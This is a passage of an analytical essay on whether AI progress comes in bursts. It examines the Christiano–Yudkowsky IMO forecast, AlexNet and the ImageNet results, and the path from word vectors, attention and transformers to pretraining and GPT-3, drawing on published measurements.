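The difference from Hanson's view would show up if the supply of compute stopped growing for five years while the number of researchers kept rising. Progress should continue at a reasonable pace if it is mainly an accumulation of small ideas, since people would keep having them, but it should slow sharply if compute sets the pace. If the resource view is right, bursts should also begin when spending jumps, with or without a discovery, and mostly disappear from a graph of results against compute instead of years. Accumulation alone gives no reason to expect either.

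Christiano suggested measuring how fast the compute needed for a given task falls and how fast results improve on a fixed compute budget. If progress came almost entirely from more compute, both would be slow. Henshall cites an estimate from Epoch that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which is far too fast for compute alone to explain progress. But the estimate doesn't show whether the better algorithms came from a few discoveries or from thousands of small ones.

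The resource view also has trouble separating cause from effect. Moore's law would have continued without AI, because other industries were paying for better chips. But investors increased AI budgets after seeing what neural networks could do. If they spent more because of AlexNet, then AlexNet was partly responsible for what their money bought. Even Sevilla's account begins with researchers learning that bigger models were worth the cost.

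### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six difficult problems for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

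In July 2025, an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result the same month. Both systems solved five problems but missed the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. Christiano later confirmed that the forecast about gold had come true.

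Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so he scored one bit higher under the usual scoring rule for forecasts. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, if this were their only evidence. If no AI had won gold, they would have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% ÷ 84%). Some other people at the time gave higher probabilities than either man. One commenter on Christiano's post had found a prediction market at 58% and bet it down to 40%, which they considered a good bet.

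Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. But he had also said it would be weak evidence about crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. A leap there would be compatible with his argument, and there was hardly any earlier trend to break.

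The way the result came about complicates this. Wei said that OpenAI had not used a narrow method built for the task, so the winning system came out of general-purpose language models, one of the most crowded fields in AI. Yet the result was not obviously a leap, because Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier. Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but a silver followed by a gold is what gradual progress would look like, and heavy spending on compute could explain the improvement just as well. He and Yudkowsky had tried to find a bet that more directly tested their views on crowded fields or extrapolating trends, but couldn't find one on which they clearly disagreed.

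## Computer vision after 2012

Image recognition has a longer record than AI's attempts at the Mathematical Olympiad, because one contest scored the leading systems every year from 2010 to 2017. It is also the most commonly cited example of a burst.

### The ImageNet contest

The contest took its photographs from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007. Each team received about 1.2 million training photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories such as "red fox" and "water bottle". The organisers then tested each team's program on at least 100,000 new photographs (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

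Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A program could recognise both a strawberry and an apple in a photograph but had no way to determine which one the label named. The organisers therefore allowed five answers per photograph and counted a mistake only if all five were wrong. The top-5 error is the share of photographs with a mistake.

The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed features. For example, a fixed procedure called SIFT describes a small patch of a picture by the directions of the edges in it. A second procedure combined thousands of these descriptions into one long list of numbers, and a learning algorithm then found boundaries that separated the lists for each category from the rest. More training photographs did not improve the first stage, because programmers had written it by hand. A team led by the electronics company NEC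 won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%, and Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%.

### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet learned all its features from the photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes its eight layers, the first five of which are convolutional. Each pattern detector in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights that slides across the whole picture, so the network doesn't have to learn the same pattern again for every position. AlexNet's first layer has 96 detectors, each 11 pixels square. In the last three layers, each unit connects to every unit in the layer before.

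The network still had 60 million weights, which made training slow. Part of the solution was to use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Older units used an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. On the flat parts, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so the training algorithm gets little information about which way to adjust the weight. Networks with ReLUs trained several times faster.

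The team also wrote software to run the network on graphics cards, which do many simple calculations at once. One gaming card didn't have enough memory, so they split the network across two. Training took five to six days.

A network this large can also overfit, meaning it memorises its training pictures and does badly on new ones. The team trained AlexNet on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph to give it more variety. They also used a new technique called dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. A unit then can't depend on particular other units, so it has to learn something useful in combination with many different ones.

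Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much some parts of AlexNet reduced its top-5 error. Using two graphics cards cut the error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a smaller network on one card. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring detectors cut it by another 1.2 points, and changing how the network summarises nearby outputs cut it by 0.3. AlexNet won by about ten points, so most of its lead must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the basic approach of training a big, deep network on a great many pictures.

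### The results year by year

In 2012 AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% using only the contest's training pictures, and 15.3% with extra pictures from ImageNet. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. The table gives the best error rate each year without extra pictures. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the later figures and also counts the entries across all the contest's tasks.

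| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in mistakes since the year before | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 25% | 115 |

AlexNet cut the error rate by the most percentage points, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors. The winning error rate fell by a factor of seven between 2011 and 2015. AlexNet accounts for 42% of that fall in percentage points but only 23% on a logarithmic scale, with later systems accounting for the rest.

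Other teams switched to deep networks almost at once. Only AlexNet's team, out of six, used one in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. Nine of the eighteen teams that entered the classification task in 2013 beat AlexNet's 2012 score. A group at Oxford cut its error rate from 27.0% with hand-designed features in 2012 to 7.3% with convolutional networks in 2014.

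Some later winners introduced substantial new ideas. The 2015 winner, ResNet, had up to 152 layers. Very deep networks had been hard to train, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) addressed this by having each group of layers learn a correction to its input. The network adds the correction to the input and passes on the sum, so a group can leave its input almost unchanged when no correction is useful.

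The ImageNet contest winners' error rate fell by about 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, and by about 21% a year over the next two years. The test itself probably explains some of the slowdown, because a program with an error rate of 2% or 3% has few real mistakes left to correct. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on about five of the 1,500 photographs they checked. They also traced roughly a quarter of the 2014 winner's mistakes to pictures that showed several of the contest's categories.

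Computers did overtake people on this test, but in a rather narrow sense. The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person who had practised on 500 photographs. A second person, who had practised on 100, had an error rate of 12%. *Deep Image* (2015) lists three systems from early 2015 that beat the first person, with error rates between 4.58% and 4.94%. Many of the first person's mistakes were between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, which most people never learn to tell apart.

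### What the discovery was

AlexNet's basic design was more than twenty years old. LeCun's networks of the 1990s read handwriting well enough that at one point they processed over 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many weights.

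Running such networks on graphics cards wasn't new either. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reported the best published results on three smaller benchmarks, using convolutional networks on graphics cards. Later that year the same Swiss group won a traffic sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%, against 1.19% for people, as group member Jürgen Schmidhuber recounts in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). The best method without neural networks made six times as many mistakes as the group's network.

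Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) presents AlexNet as a variant of his group's networks. He has an obvious interest in claiming credit, but Krizhevsky and colleagues also wrote that their two-GPU design somewhat resembled that of Cireşan, who worked in Schmidhuber's group.

ImageNet gave the Toronto team far more labelled photographs than LeCun had in the 1990s. Li's previous collection held 9,000 pictures, and ImageNet held 14 million. She and a student calculated that undergraduates would take more than 18 years to label them. They finished in about two years by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. ImageNet came out in 2009 to little interest. Li later said that AlexNet brought together neural networks, big data and computing on graphics cards for the first time.

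Krizhevsky and colleagues give much the same explanation in a prologue to a later reprint of their paper. Researchers in the 1980s had concluded that deep networks were too hard to train, but the problem was a lack of labelled data and computing power.

AlexNet mainly combined old ideas with new data and hardware. The newer ideas also helped. For example, if ReLUs made training four times faster, that equalled about four years of chip improvements under Moore's law. But ImageNet had been available since 2009, and Cireşan's group had fast networks running by early 2011. If the Toronto team had never entered, someone else would probably have produced a similar result within a few years.

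AlexNet still counts as a breakthrough because it was a demonstration that changed which methods researchers used. But it is a poor example of a rare insight that might have stayed hidden for decades, which is how Byrnes describes the brain's learning algorithm.

In principle, people can predict this kind of breakthrough by watching chips and datasets improve, but few experts did. Around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Even Li had considered neural networks outdated.

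### How big the jump was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's 2012 improvement in years of progress at the previous rate. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points the year after. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is about three years. Using the logarithm of the error rate gives four years, and using its reciprocal gives six. All three results use AlexNet's score without extra training images.

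The earlier rate is the weak point because it depends on just two winning scores. Xerox came second in 2010 with an error of 33.6%. If NEC had not entered that year, the winning error would have fallen by 7.8 points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet's jump would look small by comparison. If NEC had done slightly better, the jump could have passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

| Winning error in 2010 | Jump, by error | Jump, by log of error | Jump, by reciprocal of error |
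|---|---|---|---|
| 33.6% (NEC absent) | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 28.2% (actual) | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 27.0% (NEC slightly better) | 7 years | 9 years | 12 years |

The contest's organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and swapped another 90 for dog breeds in 2012. This may be why the 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

AlexNet still had a real lead over earlier systems. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also reports that AlexNet's error on the 2010 photographs was 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best earlier system. It is unclear how many years of progress at the earlier rate that lead represents. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous", so its result is equally weak evidence against a large discontinuity and for a small one. The result also covers only the step in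 2012, not the fast progress that followed.

### What the burst consisted of

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the FLOP needed to train newer networks to AlexNet's accuracy. Holding accuracy fixed let them separate better methods from extra compute. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They estimated that Moore's law made computing 11 times cheaper over the same period.

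| Network | Compute saved relative to AlexNet | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 times | 2.6 times |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 21 times | 1.9 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25 times | 1.2 times |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 44 times | 1.8 times |

GoogLeNet made the largest gain, but it accounts for only about 39% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown credit the whole improvement mainly to five ideas:

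- leaving out many of the connections between units
- batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a convenient range during training
- ResNet's method of learning corrections
- letting a program search for good architectures
- choosing a sensible size for the network

They ran few experiments to separate the effects of these ideas and relied partly on the inventors' own accounts, which tend to emphasise whatever was new. Their list suggests that progress was moderately lumpy, with several sizeable ideas but none that accounted for most of it.

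Such a list could also miss many smaller refinements. In *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Tong He, Zhi Zhang and colleagues at Amazon credited much of the recent progress to changes in training procedure. Researchers often mentioned these changes only in passing or included them only in their code.

The 44-fold figure is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training photographs. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold reduction in training compute. They also found that a small adjustment to how the newer networks trained often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

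A bigger problem for the debate about bursts is that the measurements start with AlexNet, so they leave out any compute that AlexNet itself saved. Nobody knows how much compute an older method would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the first system to achieve something new might represent a 100-fold efficiency gain or more. If AlexNet's gain was that large, it exceeded all the improvements of the next seven years combined, but if it was fivefold, it was only a little bigger than GoogLeNet's.

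In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a formula that predicts a vision model's accuracy from its compute, training data and year, using published results from 124 models. If a later model does better than an earlier one with the same compute and data, they attribute the difference to better algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The nine-month estimate matches the Epoch figure that Henshall cited.

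That interval is very wide once the gains compound. Over seven years, halving every nine months reduces the compute needed about 650-fold. Halving every 25 months reduces it about tenfold, and halving every four months about two-million-fold. Hernandez and Brown's estimate is well inside this range. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is probably too low, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Better algorithms make more difference at accuracies that older networks could hardly reach with any amount of compute.

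They also estimated how much each factor contributed to the gains in accuracy. A factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are added, because a better algorithm may add more accuracy if the extra compute is already there. They therefore calculated each factor's contribution in every possible order and took the average.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
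| AlexNet | ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

ResNet50 is a smaller relative of the 2015 winner, ResNeXt-101 is a later network of the same family, and ViT-e is a much larger model from 2022. Most of the progress therefore came from better algorithms in the years just after AlexNet, and from more compute and data later.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that increased compute accounts for only about a third of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet50, which counts against the view that compute determines the pace of progress.

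Object detection, a related task in which a program has to find and outline every object in a picture, offers a cleaner comparison. The winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100 between 2013 and 2014, but the training set also grew, so Russakovsky and colleagues checked how much the new data had helped. It raised the score of the 2013 winner's system from 22.6 to 26.3, and the same team's improved system reached 32.0. The better method therefore added 5.7 points, compared with 3.7 from the extra data.

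Money could still have mattered by paying for more researchers. Contest entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. The new ideas may have come quickly because many more people were looking for them, which would fit Hanson's point about resources.

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that algorithms improved at a constant rate, so their formula also cannot show whether the improvement came in bursts. They made this assumption because they had too little data to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the pace really was constant.

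### Where image recognition stands now

In July 2017, the organisers handed the contest over to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions (ImageNet, 2017). Researchers continued to use the photographs as a benchmark. By 2022, ViT-e's first guess was right about 91% of the time, compared with about 63% for AlexNet. With so little room left for improvement, researchers can no longer use ImageNet to tell whether the field is speeding up. General-purpose AI models now routinely recognise what is in a photograph and can also answer questions about it.

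ViT-e is a transformer, not a convolutional network, so vision took its next major architecture from language processing. Vision transformers are worthwhile only at scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer only as much compute as LeCun's 1989 network had used, and the transformer performed poorly.

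## Language processing from word vectors to GPT-3

The transformer began as a translation program three years before GPT-3. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* credits GPT-3 to the transformer's "maturation", a word that covers a lot of other work. Researchers changed their methods several times between 2013 and 2020 and often measured what each change added, so the record shows fairly well whether one discovery set off the burst.

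### Reading one word at a time

A language program first has to turn words into numbers. Numbering the words in a dictionary doesn't capture that "big" is closer in meaning to "large" than to "Tuesday". A word vector is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a network learns from text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained one version by having a network guess a word from the four words before it and the four after. With their vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

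Word vectors already had a long history when Mikolov and colleagues simplified the network that learns them by removing its middle layer, which let it learn from much more text. One earlier network had taken about eight weeks to train on 320 million words, while theirs needed less than a day for 1.6 billion. But each word still had only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about mortgages.

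Researchers used recurrent networks to process whole sentences. A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and keeps a running summary, which is another list of numbers. After each word, it calculates a new summary from the old one and the word's vector. In the simplest version, information from early words soon fades.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, adds a separate memory controlled by "gates". Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every word. They set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new word to add and how much to pass on. If the "keep" gate stays close to 1, the network can still have a record at the twentieth word that the subject was plural.

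Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two LSTMs to translate English into French. The first converts the English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the second turns those numbers into French. BLEU, the usual score for translation, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. Five of these pairs working together scored 34.8. A standard program that assembled translations from a table of phrases scored 33.3, and the best system of the time scored 37.0.

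Feeding in the words of each English sentence in reverse order raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. The team thought this helped because it put the first few English words close to the first few French ones.

### Attention

The second LSTM had to work from a single summary, however long the sentence was. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this bottleneck with a mechanism called attention. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each English word. Before it writes a French word, it scores how relevant each English word is at that point. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the lists.

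Suppose three English words score 2, 1 and 0. The network raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. When Bahdanau and colleagues' network translated "European Economic Area", it first put most of the weight on "Area" and wrote "zone", then moved back to "Economic" and "European".

With the same data and training procedure, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. The network without attention did much worse on long sentences, but the one with attention still worked well on sentences of 50 words or more. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a gain of 5 BLEU points in translation between English and German over systems that lacked attention but used other recent improvements. By the end of 2016, Google, Baidu and the translation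 company Systran had adopted recurrent networks with attention. Machine translation therefore had its own burst of progress before the transformer existed.

### The transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network and kept the attention. In a transformer, each word in a sentence gathers information directly from the others. The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned grids of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The better one word's query matches another word's key, the more of the other word's value it takes in. For the whole sentence at once, the calculation is:

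attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables containing every word's query, key and value, and d is the number of entries in each key. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for every pair of words. Softmax is the step that turned scores of 2, 1 and 0 into percentages. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that almost all the weight falls on one word, which would make training difficult.

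In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the query for "it" might match the key for "trophy" most closely, so the new vector for "it" would contain a lot of information about the trophy. The original transformer did eight such calculations in parallel in each layer, which let it follow several kinds of relationship at once. It also used ResNet's method of learning corrections. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the network added a code for each word's position.

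This design suits graphics cards, which do many calculations simultaneously. An LSTM can't process the fiftieth word of a sentence until it has finished the forty-ninth, so much of the card is idle. A transformer layer can process all fifty at once. During training, the model already has the correct translation, so it can learn to predict every word in parallel, with the later words hidden from each prediction. When someone uses the trained model, it still writes one word at a time.

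The table compares the transformer with the best earlier systems, each of which combined several networks. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the compute.

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Training compute for French (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTMs with attention (2016) | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Convolutional networks with attention (2017) | 26.36 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
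| Small transformer (2017) | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer (2017) | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer beat the best earlier systems by 2.0 points in German and 0.5 in French. The best French score had risen from 37.0 to 41.3 over the previous three years, or about a point and a half a year, so the transformer's gain in French equaled about four months of progress. The German gain was more impressive because the two best earlier systems were almost level. But both gains were much smaller than those from attention, or even from reading the English backwards. The bigger change was in compute, since the transformer used about a fiftieth as much as the best earlier system for French and under a third as much for German.

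Even the transformer's small lead in quality may have come partly from better training. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), a team that included two of the transformer's inventors, gave an LSTM system techniques that had arrived with the transformer, such as running several attention calculations side by side. The improved LSTM scored 28.5 in German, against 27.9 for the large transformer in the same tests, and 41.0 against 40.7 in French. It had about the same number of weights but trained on 32 graphics cards, twice as many as the transformer. In 2018, the transformer's clearest advantage in translation was that it trained faster on the same hardware.

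### Pretraining

To learn translation, a network needs sentences that people have already translated, and the German test came with only 4.5 million sentence pairs. Many other language tasks had a few thousand labelled examples. Pretraining reduces the need for such examples. Developers first train a network to predict missing words in ordinary text, which already contains the right answers. They then "fine-tune" the network by training it a little further on labelled examples of the task they care about.

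Word vectors were already a limited kind of pretraining, since a network could start with them but had to learn everything else from scratch. Early in 2018, two groups using LSTMs showed that pretraining the whole network could help much more.

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which reads a sentence in both directions and gives each word a vector that depends on its context. "Bank" could now have different vectors in different sentences. Adding ELMo to existing systems for six tasks cut their errors by 6% to 25% and set a new record on each task.

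Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pretrained an LSTM on Wikipedia and then fine-tuned the whole network. Their method, ULMFiT, cut errors by 18% to 24% on most of the six text datasets. With only 100 labelled examples, it classified film reviews as well as a network trained from scratch on ten times as many.

Other researchers had proposed fine-tuning a language model in 2015. Howard and Ruder argued that the idea hadn't spread because nobody knew how to keep networks from memorising small sets of examples or forgetting what they had learned before. Their solution included training the last layer first and then bringing in the earlier layers one at a time. This fits Hanson's view that big ideas depend on smaller ones.

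In June 2018, OpenAI combined pretraining with a transformer in GPT, which learned by predicting the next word and so could use only the words before it. Google's BERT followed in October. It learned by filling in words hidden at random, which let it use the words on both sides (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

BERT improved on GPT through several changes. Across eight tasks, GPT averaged 75.1 points, only about one point more than the best earlier systems. A version of BERT the same size as GPT averaged 79.6, though it was trained on about four times as much text. Tripling BERT's size to 340 million weights raised the average to 82.1. The new method and extra text together therefore added 4.5 points, and the larger size added 2.5.

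### Scaling up to GPT-3

Transformer language models grew from about 100 million weights in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that May, had 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes its approach as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training.

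GPT-3 could do many tasks without fine-tuning. A user could describe the task in words, perhaps with a few dozen examples, and the model would continue the pattern with its weights unchanged. Without examples, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with them. Fine-tuned systems could still score about 90.

Yudkowsky said that many abilities seemed to appear all at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, the smallest with 125 million weights, and found that results improved fairly smoothly with size on most tasks. Part of the apparent jump therefore came from comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 without the sizes in between. Arithmetic fits Yudkowsky's claim better, because the largest model could reliably add two-digit numbers and the next largest, with 13 billion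 weights, often couldn't.

### How fast the scores rose

The burst is easiest to see in tests of language understanding. GLUE, introduced in 2018, combines nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. The best score was 68.9 before GPT, which raised it to 72.8. BERT reached 80.5 four months later, and by mid-2019 other pretrained transformers had passed the human score of 87.1.

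GLUE's creators had by then introduced a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE. The best score on it rose from about 71 to 89 in the first five months, but took another fifteen months to pass the human score of 89.8.

Researchers proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. It tests whether a program can work out what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone isn't enough. In 2016, the winner of a public contest got 58% right, when guessing would give about 50%. The best systems reached 90% in 2019, and GPT-3 got 88.6% in 2020 without fine-tuning.

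| Test | Introduced | Human score | When AI reached it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2011 | 92% to 96% | Reached 90% in 2019 | About 8 years to come close |
| SQuAD 1.1 (finding answers in a passage) | 2016 | 91.2 | By autumn 2018 | About 2 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SWAG (choosing what happens next) | August 2018 | 85.0 | October 2018 | 2 months |
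| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 months |

These times don't show that progress sped up steadily, because the tests differ in difficulty and researchers designed the newer ones when systems were already better. The Winograd test is the most useful for dating the burst, since it stayed the same while the methods changed. By 2016, systems did barely better than guessing on it, and most of the remaining improvement came in the next three years.

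SQuAD gives BERT less of the credit. BERT scored 93.2, but another system had already reached 91.7, just above the human score.

Progress also varied between tasks, which an average can obscure. From the systems that preceded GPT to the larger version of BERT, the score on GLUE's grammar task rose from 35.0 to 60.5, while accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews rose only from 93.2% to 94.9%. Devlin and colleagues excluded one of GLUE's nine tasks, based on Winograd sentences, from their comparison because they considered it problematic.

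### Tests that were easier than they looked

Some of the fast progress came from flaws in the tests. In several of them, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers found in 2018 that a simple program could get 67% right on one of these tests, SNLI, after reading only the second sentence, compared with about 33% for guessing. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues. For example, they used words like "nobody" more often in contradictions.

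SWAG is the most extreme case. Two months after its release, BERT scored 86.3%, slightly better than one human expert but below the 88.0% from combining five people's answers. HellaSwag, a new version published in 2019, had wrong answers that were harder for a program to spot. BERT's score fell to 47%, while people still got about 96%. With the flaws fixed, AI took about four years to match people, which GPT-4 did in 2023.

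It would be wrong to discount every result that heavily, because SWAG was unusually weak and SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen to be harder. The flaws also undermine comparisons with people more than comparisons between systems, since older programs could have used the same clues and still scored lower. Some of BERT's advantage may have come from being better at finding clues, but ELMo and ULMFiT helped on a wide range of tasks, and those tasks are unlikely to all have had the same flaws.

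Brown and colleagues warned that fine-tuned systems can match people on a test and still be worse at the task the test is meant to measure. GPT-3 had less chance to pick up clues peculiar to each test, since it didn't train on thousands of examples from it. It still performed well on many tests, though some sentences from the Winograd test had appeared in its training text. It did poorly on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models.

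### Which discovery set off the burst

In translation, attention is the strongest candidate for a single breakthrough. It produced the largest measured gains, and the transformer depends on it. But attention appeared in 2014, and two years later the best programs still scored close to chance on the Winograd test. Attention alone can't explain why so many other tasks improved in 2018.

The transformer explains why training much larger models became practical. It doesn't explain the first successes of pretraining, because ELMo and ULMFiT used LSTMs.

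Pretraining best explains the progress in 2018. It let one network improve at many tasks at once, including tasks with few labelled examples. When OpenAI removed pretraining from GPT, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average only to 69.1. The LSTM had a single layer and GPT had twelve, so a better LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

Scaling explains most of the difference between GPT and GPT-3, since the basic method hardly changed, but it doesn't explain the earlier gains. Before BERT, making pretrained LSTMs bigger had given mixed results. In one case, going from 200 units to 600 helped, but going to 1,000 brought no further improvement. Devlin and colleagues found that a bigger BERT did better even on a task with only 3,600 labelled examples. They suggested that their results differed from the earlier ones because they fine-tuned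 the whole network, whereas the earlier work had kept the pretrained part fixed.

I don't think the burst had a single cause, though I would choose pretraining if I had to name one discovery. Pretraining gave a large network enough to learn from, the transformer made it practical to train, and scaling relied on both. In vision, one demonstration in 2012 persuaded almost everyone within two years, whereas language researchers changed their methods through at least three results, namely attention, the transformer and the pretrained models of 2018. This supports the claim that breakthroughs speed a field up, but it is poor evidence that a single insight can cause a burst on its own.

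### Whether it was a jump in spending

Language models also began to grow much faster around this time. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* covers 139 systems built between 1952 and 2021. From 2000, the number of weights in a typical system doubled every 18 to 24 months. Sometime between 2016 and 2018, the doubling time for language models fell to four to eight months. Epoch AI found no such speedup around 2012, when AlexNet appeared.

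Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, found a similar change across 238 systems. Model sizes grew by about 26% a year before 2018 and roughly eightfold a year afterwards. Without models above 70 billion weights, growth after 2018 was still about threefold a year, so GPT-3 and its rivals account for only part of the change.

Models with more weights don't always take more compute to train. A large set of word vectors from 2014 had about 10 billion weights, several times as many as GPT-2, but it was closer to a lookup table than to a deep network. AlphaZero had fewer weights than AlexNet but took almost 100,000 times as much compute to train. Villalobos and colleagues note that the growth of training compute across AI had already sped up around 2015. The later break in model sizes may therefore partly reflect companies moving their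 biggest experiments from games to language, where models have many more weights for the same compute.

Spending on training language models clearly jumped. The large transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, roughly 14,000 times as much. Moore's law would account for less than a threefold increase over those three years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that extra compute contributed more than better algorithms to the progress of language models between 2012 and 2023. This supports the view that spending determined much of the pace of progress, especially after 2018.

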